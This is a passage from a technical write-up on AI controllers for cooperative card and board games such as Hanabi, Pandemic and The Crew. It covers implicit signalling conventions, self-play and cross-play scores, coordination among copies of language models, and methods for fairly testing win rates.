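4. Let the seat look up its actual observation in the rule and take the action given there.
5. Everyone sees the action. The coordinator rules out every arrangement in which the rule would have produced a different action, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. It also takes account of any card that has just become public.
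6. Repeat from step 3 for the next seat.

The coordinator now has a one-player problem, in which the positions are beliefs and the moves are rules. If V(b) is the highest expected number of further points from belief b, then

V(b) = maxᵧ E[r + V(b′)]

Here γ ranges over the possible rules, r is the number of points the move scores, and b′ is the belief after everyone has seen it. A program can in principle solve this backwards from the end of the game. (Nayyar and colleagues minimise a cost instead of maximising a score, but the calculation is the same.)

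The coordinator can provably do exactly as well as the best joint policy. Any joint policy tells each player what to do for each combination of common and private information. Fixing the common information leaves a rule that maps private information to actions, and the coordinator could have issued that rule. Conversely, the players can work out for themselves any rule the coordinator would issue, because it depends only on things they all know.

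The seats therefore don't need to exchange messages during the game. A controller can also run the coordinator as an actual part of the program and give its belief to every seat, as long as the coordinator never receives the private cards.

Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the reduction in search with two decision-makers who each see one common bit and one private bit, then choose 0 or 1. Each can see four combinations of bits, so each has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies, which makes 256 pairs of policies. The coordinator can treat the two values of the common bit separately. For each value, each decision-maker has four possible rules for choosing based on the private bit, which makes 16 pairs of rules, or 32 pairs to check in total.

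The number of rules still grows very quickly. If a player has three possible actions and might see any of five hands, there are 3⁵ = 243 rules. With ten possible hands, there are 59,049. In two-player Hanabi, the partner's starting hand has about nine million possibilities, counting the order of the cards. Even with only two actions, the number of rules would have about 2.7 million digits. The method therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty that makes Dec-POMDPs so hard in the worst case.

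### How an ordinary move can carry a message

The coordinator chooses rules partly for the information they will reveal. Suppose two Hanabi players have one turn each left and no hint tokens. The first player must discard one of two worthless cards, one on the left and one on the right. The second player must then play one of two unknown cards. One would complete the last stack, and the other would lose the team its last life. The good card is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and only the first player can see which.

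The two discards are equally useful in themselves. But the first player has two possible observations and two actions, so the coordinator has four rules to choose from:

| Rule for the first player | What the discard reveals | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Always discard the left card | Nothing | 50% |
| Always discard the right card | Nothing | 50% |
| Discard on the same side as the partner's good card | Where the good card is | 100% |
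| Discard on the opposite side | Where the good card is | 100% |

Under the third rule, if the first player discards the left card, the coordinator rules out the arrangement with the good card on the right. Its belief that the good card is on the left rises from one half to certainty, so its rule for the second player is to play the left card. The first player has used the discard to tell the second player which card to play, without giving a hint.

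A controller that reads every hand would also succeed every time, so the score alone doesn't show whether a controller is cheating. A programmer can check by choosing the first player's discard with a coin toss. A second player that follows the rules then succeeds half the time, while one that sees the hidden cards still succeeds every time.

People use more elaborate signals of this kind. In a move called the finesse, one hint gets two cards played. Suppose the red stack is empty and the team needs a white 2. The third player holds a red 2, and the second player's newest card is the red 1. The first player tells the third that their card is a 2. The second player expects the third to mistake it for the white 2 and play it. The best explanation for a sensible teammate giving that hint is that the second player's own newest card is the red 1, so the second player plays it, and the red 2 can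 then be played.

### Hat-guessing codes

Some of the strongest Hanabi programs use a code based on puzzles in which people guess the colours of their own hats. HatBot uses a five-player version published in 2015. Each player has four cards and could play or discard any of them, which makes eight possible recommendations, numbered 0 to 7. There are also eight kinds of hint, since a player can name a colour or a rank to any of four teammates.

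The player giving the hint uses a fixed rule to work out a numbered recommendation for each teammate, adds up the four numbers, and gives the hint whose number is the remainder after dividing by 8. Suppose the recommendations for players B, C, D and E are 2, 5, 0 and 6. They add up to 13, so player A gives hint number 5. Player B can see the hands of C, D and E and works out their recommendations, which add up to 11 and leave a remainder of 3. Since 5 − 3 = 2, B's own recommendation must be 2. C, D and E work out theirs the same way, so all four players get a recommendation from one hint.

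In the tests by Bard and colleagues, HatBot averaged 22.56 points out of 25 with five players. WTFWThat, a program that uses a similar code to describe cards instead of recommending moves, averaged 24.89 and had a perfect score in 91.5% of games. With two players, WTFWThat averaged only 19.45, as expected, because the code saves hints by informing several teammates at once and each player in a two-player game has only one teammate.

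### Agents that learn their own signals

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) applies the common-information method to two-player Hanabi. Its program, BAD, avoids listing all the rules by training a neural network to choose an action for each private observation separately. Both players use the same random numbers, agreed before the game, so each can reconstruct the other's whole rule. When one of them acts, BAD samples possible hands and keeps those for which the rule would have given that action. It also tracks each card's probabilities separately, an approximation that makes the calculation manageable.

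BAD averaged 24.17 points, or 23.92 if games in which the team lost all its lives count as zero. Under one of its conventions, when a player hinted red or yellow, the partner played their newest card next more than 80% of the time, whichever cards were that colour. Foerster and colleagues estimate that the players got about 40% of their information from conventions, and the rest from the literal content of the hints and from counting cards.

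Search during play raised the scores further. In *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021), a learned policy averaged 24.23 points with two players. SPARTA, an existing search method, raised this to 24.61. The paper's own method, which continues training the policy during the game, averaged 24.62, with perfect scores in about 76% of games. The 0.01-point difference between the two methods is too small to matter. According to the paper, looking one move ahead for each player in SPARTA would mean comparing about 20²⁰ joint policies, which helps explain why neither method considers every option.

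The table gives average self-play scores. The best results in 2022 are taken from *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022). The 2025 results come from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025), which used a standard reinforcement-learning method without search during play.

| Program | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
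|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTFWThat, a hand-written code (tested in 2019) | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| Best general learned agent in the 2019 tests | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| Best listed in 2022, all with search | 24.62 | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |
| Standard reinforcement learning (2025) | 24.51 | 24.76 | 24.59 | 24.09 |

The best programs for three to five players in 2022 combined WTFWThat's code with SPARTA. Learned agents have since scored within a point of them, and in November 2026 Chirra and colleagues measured 24.53 for a standard learned agent with two players. There is little left to gain in self-play because some deals make a score of 25 impossible. Foerster and colleagues give 24.9 as the best known two-player average, even for players who cheat by looking at their own cards.

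### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, all the seats use policies that trained together. In cross-play, they use policies from separate training runs or separate programmers. For two players, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, calculate the cross-play score of policies π and ρ by trying both ways of seating them:

XP(π, ρ) = ½ · [J(π¹, ρ²) + J(ρ¹, π²)]

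J is the team's average score, and the small numbers show which seat each half of the policy plays.

In the discarding example, suppose one program learns to discard on the same side as the good card and another learns to discard on the opposite side. Each always succeeds with a copy of itself, but the two always fail together. If programs are equally likely to learn either convention, a random pair succeeds half the time, which is no better than playing without one.

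Hanabi agents also use hints in incompatible ways. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was probably safe to discard, and another that used different colours to show which card to play. A partner who misreads a hint may play the wrong card, and three wrong plays reduce the score to zero.

Forkel and colleagues measured the effect by training several sets of agents with the same method but different random starting points. The table compares ordinary training with training that strongly rewards agents for keeping their choices random.

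| Players | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | More random: self-play | More random: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The reward for randomness discourages agents from settling on a signal by accident. Forkel and colleagues proved that if the reward is large enough, training leads to the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy treats interchangeable things alike. The proof assumes policies stored as tables and exact, continuous training, so it doesn't strictly apply to the neural networks in the experiment. After training, the agents always take their policy's most probable action instead of choosing at random. A different network design raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59.

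Another remedy, Other-Play, uses the game's symmetries. The rules of Hanabi treat red and blue alike, so a convention that gives red a special meaning is arbitrary. During training, Other-Play relabels the colours separately for each player. Signals that depend on red then fail, but players can still learn signals that depend on a card's rank or on which card is newest. The programmer has to know the symmetries in advance, and training may still lead to any of several incompatible policies.

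Off-Belief Learning instead limits what agents can infer from one another's past moves, by having them interpret those moves as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments, it scored 24.30 in two-player cross-play. But one training run took more than 240 hours, compared with more than 40 for the standard method.

These remedies can lower a team's score. Forkel and colleagues describe a game where Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, or show Bob the animal and lose 3. Partners who have agreed on a meaning for the light always score 10. Strangers who chose opposite meanings lose 10, so they do better if Alice shows the animal, which scores 7. If showing the animal loses 8 points instead, the team can still score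 2, but agents trained with a large enough reward for randomness give up and take a guaranteed 1 point.

The trouble arises because the two meanings of the light are equally good. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point with Tiny Hanabi, a toy game whose original payoffs have a single best convention. Partners could clash only after the paper made the payoffs symmetrical, which gave the game two equally good conventions.

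A high cross-play score between training runs doesn't show that an agent can play with everyone. Wolski and colleagues tested Other-Play agents in Yokai, a cooperative card game. The agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners whose implementation differed in its details, but all of them used the same training method.

Chirra and colleagues tested Hanabi agents with less similar partners. Agents trained with a strong reward for randomness averaged 24.43 points with one another, 11.64 with bots that had learned from human games, and only 4.41 with a bot that follows written conventions popular among human players. An agent that used Off-Belief Learning averaged 19.70 with the human-like bots but only 5.19 with the convention-following bot, which used signals the agent had never learned. To remedy this, Chirra and colleagues used language models to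 help give an agent the written conventions beforehand.

### When one controller holds every seat

A controller that plays every seat doesn't need these remedies, because it can give all the seats the same convention before the game. It doesn't matter that red means "play your newest card" in one program and blue means it in another. Self-play is the right test for such a controller, so its designer can choose whichever training method scores highest in self-play. In the game with the cat and the dog, the controller should use the light and take the 10 points.

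Each player has a separate view of the game but can interpret the others' moves, because it knows exactly how they choose them. This lets a team score close to the maximum of 25 in Hanabi, even though players never see their own cards.

The seats must follow the same policy, however. Bard and colleagues paired a learned agent with SmartBot, a hand-written program that assumes its partners play exactly as it does. SmartBot crashed in every game because its partner made moves that this assumption ruled out. A controller could cause a similar failure by updating only one seat's policy, or by combining the best first seat from one training run with the best second seat from another. Search can also cause problems, since two seats that sample different possible hands may interpret the same move differently. The programmer can prevent this by giving both seats the same random numbers for any calculation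 based on common information.

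## Language models in every seat

A large language model can play a board game it has never trained on. A program describes the rules and the position in text, and the model replies with a move. The information available to each player depends on the model's context, which is all the text it receives before it replies: the instructions, the position, and any notes or earlier messages.

### Three ways to fill the seats

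| Arrangement | What the seats share | Cost | Information rules it can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one context | All hands, plans and notes | One call can plan for the whole team | Open information, as in Pandemic |
| Copies of one model, separate contexts | The model and any instructions written before the game | One call per turn, plus one for every message | Private cards too, if each prompt holds only that seat's view |
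| Different models | Only the written instructions | The same calls, plus the work of finding models that play well together | The same as for copies |

A single context suits Pandemic because every player is allowed to know everything in the prompt. The model can plan the medic's trip to Manila and the scientist's turn there in one reply. *MindAgent* (2023) used this arrangement in a cooking game called CuisineWorld, where a single model, such as GPT-4, directed several agents at once.

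In Hanabi, using a single context for all seats would break the rules. The prompt for the first seat shows the second seat's cards, and they are still in the conversation when the second seat moves. Telling the model to ignore them can't guarantee that they won't affect its choice. The program could clear the context between turns, but the seats would then have separate contexts.

The cost depends mostly on how much text the model reads and writes. An easy four-player game of Pandemic has up to 23 turns, so it takes up to 23 calls if each call plans one turn, whether or not the seats share a context. If all four copies also write a message before every turn, they need up to 92 more calls.

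Repeating the whole conversation in every call also uses many more tokens. If each turn adds the same amount of text, the model reads 276 turns' worth over a 23-turn game instead of 23. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* that a player's full record did not fit into the models' contexts in Hanabi games longer than 30 turns. A program can instead send a description of the current position with a few notes from earlier turns.

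### Copies that cannot send messages

Copies of one model might coordinate without talking, because they tend to reason alike. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested this with 13 models and about 53,000 one-round games. They told each copy that the others were the same model, showed it the payoffs, and asked how likely it was to choose each action. The copies answered at the same time, with no messages or shared memory. The researchers also rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first one wouldn't look like coordination.

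They scored each result against a Nash equilibrium:

s = (a − N) / (O − N) if a ≥ N

s = (a − N) / (N − W) if a < N

Here a is the copies' combined payoff, O is the best possible, W is the worst, and N is the payoff in the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same policy. A score of 0 matches that equilibrium, 1 is the best outcome and −1 is the worst.

This is a low standard for a team. In the earlier example with plans A and B, the worst such equilibrium wins about 32% of the time. Two copies that both settled on the worse plan, B, would win 50% of the time and score 0.64. A controller that controlled both seats would choose plan A for both and score 1.

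Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of two-player game that counted towards the results. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four of them. Its other scores, from 0.47 to 0.60, came from games in which the players' interests partly conflict, such as the prisoner's dilemma, so they matter less for a game in which all players share the same outcome.

The other 11 models were open-weight, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They were generally better at choosing the same action as each other than at choosing different ones. When both players gained by choosing different actions, several scored below −0.5. Two copies of a model with the same information tend to make the same choice, which is wrong in such a game.

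Larger groups did worse. Sinishaw and colleagues split four to six copies of a model into two teams, but left out Gemini and GPT-5.6 because of cost. In the game that rewarded the teams for making similar choices, two models tied for the best score with two actions, 0.13. One of them, Gemma 4 e4B, scored −0.12 with three actions.

Pandemic should be easier in one respect for copies of the same model, because its players have different roles and take turns, while the players in these tests were interchangeable and moved at the same time.

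### Conventions that nobody agreed on

Copies have more trouble when a signal could mean two things. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, a November 2026 study, covers nine small problems, including the cat-and-dog game. In its version of the game, showing Bob the animal takes 5 points off the team's score instead of 3, so Alice's safe choice earns the team 5 points overall.

With a copy in each seat, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 points and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75. Grok consistently turned the light on no matter which animal Alice saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal. A game counted as a failure if its score was at or below a set threshold, and the two models had failure rates between 4% and 53% in seven of the nine problems.

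Gemini 3 Pro coordinated with itself because it consistently used the light to mean a cat. In one game, GPT-5.2 played Bob and took the light to mean a dog. Each model's written reasoning described its own reading as the natural one.

GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it had shown Bob the animal about 75% of the time. With the extra information, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Newer models weren't reliably better. At their highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 showed the animal 74% of the time, Grok 4.5 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11%.

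Some models also chose differently when the researchers translated the game into German or replaced "on" and "off" with red and blue lights, although the payoffs stayed the same. A controller should therefore describe the game to every seat in the same words.

One remedy in the study was a short instruction telling both players to avoid arbitrary conventions. GPT-5.2 and Grok then both scored 5 every time. But in a ten-round version, where players could settle on a convention as they went, the same instruction cut Grok's average from 95.80 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 82.71 to 50, because both models kept choosing the safe option.

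Someone who controls both seats can instead write a convention, such as "light on means cat", into both prompts.

### Writing the policy before the game

A language model can also write a program that plays every seat. The study calls this a code agent, and calls a model that chooses each move during the game a text agent. The code agent has only the rules before play begins, so it can set a convention for all the seats without seeing anyone's cards, much as the coordinator does in the common-information method.

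The table gives average scores when the same model, or the same program, played both seats.

| Problem | Grok 4.1 Fast, text | Grok 4.1 Fast, code | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | −0.75 | 10.00 | 4.50 | 9.58 |
| Tiny Hanabi with two equally good conventions | 7.80 | 10.00 | 7.88 | 9.67 |
| Fragile bridge | −149.69 | −9.00 | −13.00 | −12.84 |
| Narrow tunnel | −5.58 | −5.17 | −8.92 | −5.33 |
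| Matching levers | 6.08 | 5.11 | 7.24 | 5.44 |

In the bridge problem, the team loses a point each turn, and loses 1,000 if both players stay on the bridge for more than one turn in a row. In the tunnel problem, two players have to swap ends, but part of the tunnel has room for only one. In the last problem, which has ten rounds, the players get a point each time they pull the same one of five levers, but each player sees the levers numbered differently.

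The programs did especially well on the first two problems, where a convention fixed in advance is most useful. Neither method's lever result is as impressive as it looks, because two players would average 8 points if one kept the same lever and the other tried each in turn until they matched.

These scores may understate how well both methods work for a single controller, because the prompts asked the models to prepare for unfamiliar partners. Programs that the same model wrote separately could also play badly together. In the cat-and-dog game, Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 9.17 when one program played both seats, but −7.50 when two separately written programs were paired. A designer should therefore ask for one program that contains the rules for every seat.

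The program also needs a trial run. DeepSeek V3.2's programs averaged −598 on the bridge problem, so the bridge often collapsed even though each program controlled both players.

### Hanabi and The Crew

The November study also used a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks, three hint tokens and one life. Most failures again came from a convention that only one player was following. For example, one player assumed that all hinted cards would eventually be safe to play, but the player who gave the hint was not following that rule. Telling the players to avoid arbitrary conventions did not improve the scores.

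Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models in the full game with two to five players, using a separate copy of the model in each seat. Each model played ten games at each player count. Models that reason at length before answering generally scored above 13 points out of 25, and the others below 10. The best averaged about 15 to 18. Grok-3-mini, for example, scored 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four when its prompt included strategy advice and a list of what each card could still be.

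Agents trained specifically for Hanabi average more than 24 in self-play. These language-model scores were counted more leniently, since teams that lost all their lives kept the points they had made. But the leading models in the test, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

The prompt and test conditions can greatly change a model's score. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reported a two-player score of 6 for DeepSeek R1, while Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with a simple prompt.

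Agashe and colleagues, who published the LLM-Coordination benchmark in 2025, used a Hanabi agent that reasoned about what its partner knew, chose a move, and then checked the move for fatal mistakes. They also questioned models about fixed positions to find out why coordination failed. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* says this had limited success. It adds that language-model agents in Overcooked, a cooking game for teams, have often needed specialised support software to compete with agents trained by reinforcement learning.

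Ramesh and colleagues had a language model rate the possible moves in recorded games, then used about 6,000 examples to train a small model with four billion parameters. Training raised its average score by 7.5 points, or 156%, to within about three points of the much larger o4-mini's.

The personal web page *LLMs play the Crew* reports tests of eight OpenAI models on The Crew, run when GPT-5 was the company's newest model. In each test, four copies of one model played the first mission, in which one player has to win a particular card. They played ten deals, ten times each. GPT-5 won every game on the easy and medium deals and 73% on the hard ones. The other seven models did no better than random play on the hard deals. The mission is the simplest of 50, so even GPT-5's results are weak evidence of how well it would play the later ones.

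### Three agents with different roles

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, June 2026) tested longer plans. Its game, ALEM, has a warrior, a forager and a miner who explore, gather materials, build and fight. Agents can attempt each other's specialities, but on the hardest setting these attempts succeed only 10% of the time. Some tasks require two or three agents to act in the same step. In others, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it soon afterwards, much like a card handover in Pandemic.

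The researchers tested 13 models, each time putting copies of the same model in all three roles. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the available reward for coordination on the hardest setting, almost the same as the 17.6% earned by reinforcement-learning agents trained for a billion steps. GPT-5.4 came second on ordinary tasks, with 11.8%, but earned only 4.2% for coordination. A model that plays one role well may therefore be of little help to a team.

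People still did better. Three of the researchers played one session on the hardest setting and earned 22.1% of the total reward, compared with 15.4% for Gemini, although they used only 455 of the 10,000 steps allowed.

The next table shows how the coordination reward changed when Tessera and colleagues removed one part of the setup at a time.

| Setup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
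| Everything available | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| No messages between agents | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| No private notes | 13.1% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning reduced (Gemini) or switched off (Gemma) | 9.7% | 5.5% |

Messages mattered most, because each agent saw only its own surroundings and had to arrange with the others who would act and when. In Pandemic, a single context would remove the need for these messages, so it would probably be better than separate copies, but none of these experiments compared the two on the same game.

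The notes helped Gemini more than Gemma, probably because the two models used them differently. About 69% of Gemini's notes contained an ordered plan, compared with 33% of Gemma's. Gemma's notes mostly repeated facts that the next prompt would include. A Pandemic controller should use its notes for things the board doesn't show, such as why the medic is waiting in Manila.

Mixing models reduced coordination in all six teams that Tessera and colleagues tested. They compared each team with the average of its three models when each played with copies of itself. The mixed teams scored an average of 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination, though five of the six scored higher on ordinary tasks. Coordination also depended on which model played which role. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior, and 8.6% after all three changed roles and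 Gemini became the miner.

A stronger partner helped in Hanabi. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points and teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. When Ramesh and colleagues replaced one o4-mini player with Grok-3-mini, the team's average was between those two scores. They tested only one pair of models, but the best single model is the obvious starting point for a controller that can use any model in every seat.

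### Rule errors and lost track of the board

A model that tracks the game in its own notes can make mistakes that last for the rest of the game. Ramesh and colleagues compared two ways of playing Hanabi. In one, the game software listed what each card could still be, given the hints. In the other, the models had to work this out and write it down for their next turn. With the second method, the average score fell by about 3.7 points for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 1.2 for o3. The prompts also differed in other ways, so tracking errors may not explain the whole fall.

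Pandemic has much more to track. Suppose Lagos and Kinshasa each have three yellow cubes, the neighbouring cities have none, and the players turn over the Lagos card. The outbreak in Lagos puts one cube each on São Paulo and Khartoum and sets off a second outbreak in Kinshasa, which puts another cube on Khartoum and one on Johannesburg. One card has changed three cities, added two to the outbreak counter and taken four cubes from the supply. A model that misses the second outbreak will record Johannesburg as clear and underestimate how close the team is to losing.

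Even rare mistakes add up. If a model updates the whole board correctly on 95% of turns and never repairs an error, it has only about a one-in-three chance of having a correct board after 22 turns.

A rules engine, a program that stores the position and applies the rules, avoids this problem. It can describe the current board and list the legal moves before each decision. The software in *LLMs play the Crew* does both, and returns any invalid answer to the model with an explanation. UC San Diego's *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls* similarly pairs three language models with a game engine to make its Dungeons & Dragons simulation accurate.

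The engine can't prevent a legal move based on a misunderstanding. In one game of The Crew, the team needed its commander to win the green 7. The commander was already winning the trick when GPT-4.1 Nano, trying to help, played the green 8 and lost the mission. GPT-4o-mini made a similar mistake on deals where the commander held a low target card. In 26 of 30 attempts, it led that card immediately, although any higher green card would beat it.

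GPT-5 also led a low target card in one game, for a different reason. It wrote, correctly, that the card couldn't win that trick, but wrongly concluded that the card could never win a later one and recommended losing quickly to restart. A program could catch this kind of error by searching for a sequence of legal plays that still wins the game.

Prompts also need to show which rules matter at the moment. In ALEM, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.7% on coordination when its prompt contained only the full rules of the underlying survival game. It scored 8.8% with the rules for joint tasks and reminders beside the relevant targets. In Pandemic, a prompt could similarly include a reminder that two players are one move away from being able to exchange a card.

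More detail in the prompt doesn't always help. In ten repeats of one five-player Hanabi deal, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.5 points when the prompt listed each card's possible identities and 15.4 when it didn't. A revised prompt that restored the list and asked the model to calculate probabilities raised the average to 16.1. These differences are small for ten games, but they are a reason to try several prompts.

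### Pandemic, search and language models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a language model's win rate in the full game of Pandemic or Spirit Island. The closest work on Pandemic is *Interpolative Decoding*, which uses a language model to imitate individual people in a modified version of the game. The researchers adjust the model's simulated personality until its choices resemble a particular player's. A close match doesn't show that the model plays well, since the player it copies may make poor moves.

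Published tests on modern board games have mostly involved competition. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) covers ten such games and gives its agents lists of legal actions. It compares them with a tree search that runs up to 1,024 simulations per decision, with a target of 30 seconds. The same comparison in cooperative games would show whether a language model adds anything to a conventional planner.

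The two could also work together in Pandemic:

1. The rules engine describes the board, the legal macro-actions and the chance that each threatened city will come up.
2. The language model proposes several plans for the next few turns, including both halves of any card exchange.
3. The forward model rejects illegal plans and tests the others on the same set of shuffled decks.
4. The controller plays the first step of the best plan and keeps a short note of the rest.

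RHEA has trouble finding a handover because it must change two players' turns together. A language model can propose both turns in one sentence, and the simulator can then estimate the risk of an outbreak much more reliably than the model could by reading the board.

RHEA needs many simulations for each decision, and calling a language model for each simulation would be slow. A single call could instead supply ten starting plans, and ordinary software could run the simulations. The model's plans could replace the priority list as RHEA's starting point, so the search could still improve a promising plan that contained a bad move.

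## Testing a controller, alone and beside a human player

Testing a change to a Pandemic controller, such as letting a language model write RHEA's first plan, requires many games with and without the change. Luck affects every game, and a small difference in the rules can matter more than a better search, so it is best to settle the details of the test before the first game.

### A test procedure

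A deal, in what follows, is everything that chance decides in one game: the roles, the starting hands and the order of the cards. A fair test could go like this:

1. Write down the rules, including the number of players and epidemics, the available roles and any event cards. Report each combination separately, since the A* planner won 34.27% of easy two-player games but only 1.70% of hard four-player ones.
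2. Set aside a large number of random deals for the final test, and tune the controller on different deals.
3. Have every controller play the same test deals, along with a simple baseline such as the priority list.
4. Give the controllers equal computing time, or report how long each one took and on what computer.
5. Report the number of games, the win rate with its margin of error, the average number of cures and the causes of the losses.

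The third step is easy in Pandemic. Without event cards, the players' actions don't affect which cards come up next, because they always draw two player cards and the number of infection cards depends only on the epidemics so far. One random seed can therefore fix every card in a game, including the order after each reshuffle. The controller's own simulations need a separate source of random numbers. Otherwise, a controller that ran more simulations would use more random numbers and face different cards after the next epidemic.

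Knowing why a controller loses helps a designer decide what to improve. When Sfikas and Liapis had RHEA plan three turns ahead with ten shuffles per plan, outbreaks caused 37% of its losses. With five turns and 80 shuffles, outbreaks caused 27% and the controller mostly lost by running out of cards, so faster cures would probably help that version more than better defence would.

The average number of cures is useful when wins are rare. In hard four-player games, Sauma Chacón's program that looked one action ahead won none of 3,000 games and averaged 0.21 cures, while the A* planner averaged 0.92.

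### Easy deals and lucky deals

RHEA won 40.6% of easy four-player games on ten chosen deals and 19.7% on random deals, with the same settings. To choose the ten, Sfikas and Liapis used the priority list to play 10,000 random deals 100 times each. They kept the 1,000 deals it won most often, sorted these into ten groups by win rate and game length, and took the most central deal from each group.

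The ten chosen deals inflated the priority list's win rate by a larger factor than RHEA's. The list won 8.3% of games on those deals and at most 0.7% on random ones. RHEA won about five times as often as the list on the chosen deals but at least 27 times as often on random deals, so the chosen deals understate its relative advantage.

Choosing deals by their results also picks some that were won by luck. Suppose the list had exactly a 1% chance of winning every deal. In 100 attempts at each of 10,000 deals, it would win three or more times on about 800 of them. Those 800 would make up most of the "easiest" thousand, even though all the deals were equally hard. The real deals did differ, since the list's win rate on the chosen ten ranged from 3% to 28%, but a tester who picks deals this way should measure the baseline again with new games.

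Sfikas and Liapis also tuned the controller on these ten deals, so its settings may suit those deals unusually well. They then tested the finished controller on 10,000 new random games for each combination of players and difficulty. The 19.7% is the better estimate of how well RHEA plays because it comes from these new games.

Replaying a few deals many times also leaves the win rate on deals in general uncertain. A thousand games on ten deals give the win rate on those ten with a margin of error of about three percentage points. But if win rates typically differ by 15 points from one deal to another, the margin for deals in general is about ten points, and more replays of the same ten won't reduce it.

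### Margins of error

For a win rate p over n independent games, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives a margin of 1.7 percentage points for the A* planner's 34.27% win rate over 3,000 games. With 100 games, the margin for a win rate near one third is about nine points, so a result of 33% is consistent with a true rate from 24% to 42%. Halving the margin takes four times as many games.

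Using the same deals for both controllers can save a lot of games. Suppose controllers A and B each play the same 1,000 deals, with these results:

| | B wins | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 250 | 90 |
| A loses | 50 | 610 |

Controller A wins 34% of its games and B wins 30%. Because they played the same deals, only the 140 deals on which their results differed affect the comparison. The margin of error on the difference is 2.3 points, so A is clearly better. If they had played separate random deals, the margin would be 4.1 points, and the four-point gap could be due to chance. Each controller would then need about 3,100 games to bring the margin down to 2.3 points. Using the same deals reduces the number of games needed only if the two controllers tend to win the same deals.

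The formula is unreliable when wins are very rare. The program that looked one action ahead won one of 3,000 easy four-player games, and the formula gives a range for its win rate that starts below zero. An exact binomial interval runs from about 0.001% to 0.19%.

### Why the A* planner and RHEA can't be ranked

In easy four-player games, the A* planner won 15.6% and RHEA won 19.7%. The margins of error are 1.3 and 0.8 points, so luck with the cards doesn't explain the gap. But the two programs played slightly different versions of the game, with one of the four roles changed and different rules for the researcher.

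Changing one role can easily change the win rate by four percentage points. The A* planner's win rate rose from 8.90% to 30.16% when the researcher role replaced the medic in a team with the scientist and the quarantine specialist. The A* planner also took much longer to plan.

Ranking the two methods would require running both in one rules engine, with the same roles, deals and computing time. Sfikas and Liapis have published their code and Sauma Chacón has published at least part of his, so most of the work would be making the two programs run on the same version of the game.

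### How many deals can be won at all

Even a perfect controller would lose some games, because some deals have no winning sequence of moves. A designer can estimate how many by giving a solver the order of every card, including after each future reshuffle. This turns Pandemic into a puzzle without chance. The share of winnable deals is an upper limit on any fair win rate.

Blake and Gent (2026), in *The Winnability of Klondike Solitaire and Many Other Patience Games*, estimated that 81.945% of deals are winnable in Klondike, the card game in Windows Solitaire, with a margin of 0.084 percentage points. Their program has access to all the face-down cards and searches for a sequence of moves that finishes the game. The paper's experiments, which cover dozens of games, took about 30 years of processor time in total.

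A Pandemic solver would probably leave some deals undecided, since the general game is NP-complete even with known decks. Suppose it tries 1,000 deals, finds a win in 850, proves 50 unwinnable and runs out of time on the other 100. Between 85% and 95% of the deals are winnable, so only 95% is a safe upper limit. A planner that sees the cards but can't prove a deal is lost gives only a lower limit. To prove a deal unwinnable, the solver has to search the basic actions, because a deal that can't be won with macro-actions may still be winnable without them.

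The limit may be much higher than any fair controller can reach. A team that has to guess on its last turn which of two cities to protect can expect to be right only half the time, while a solver given the next card always chooses correctly.

Hanabi has a similar limit. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) notes that players can't score 25 points on some deals, even if they see every card and the order of the deck. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* compares hat-guessing codes with players who cheat by looking at their own hands. The better code had a perfect score in more than 75% of games, only slightly worse than the cheating players. But those players followed a simple rule of thumb, so their result wasn't an upper limit.

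No one seems to have published an estimate of what share of Pandemic deals can be won. Without one, it's hard to say whether a controller that wins a third of its games is playing badly or has mostly been dealt bad cards.

### The A* planner with human partners

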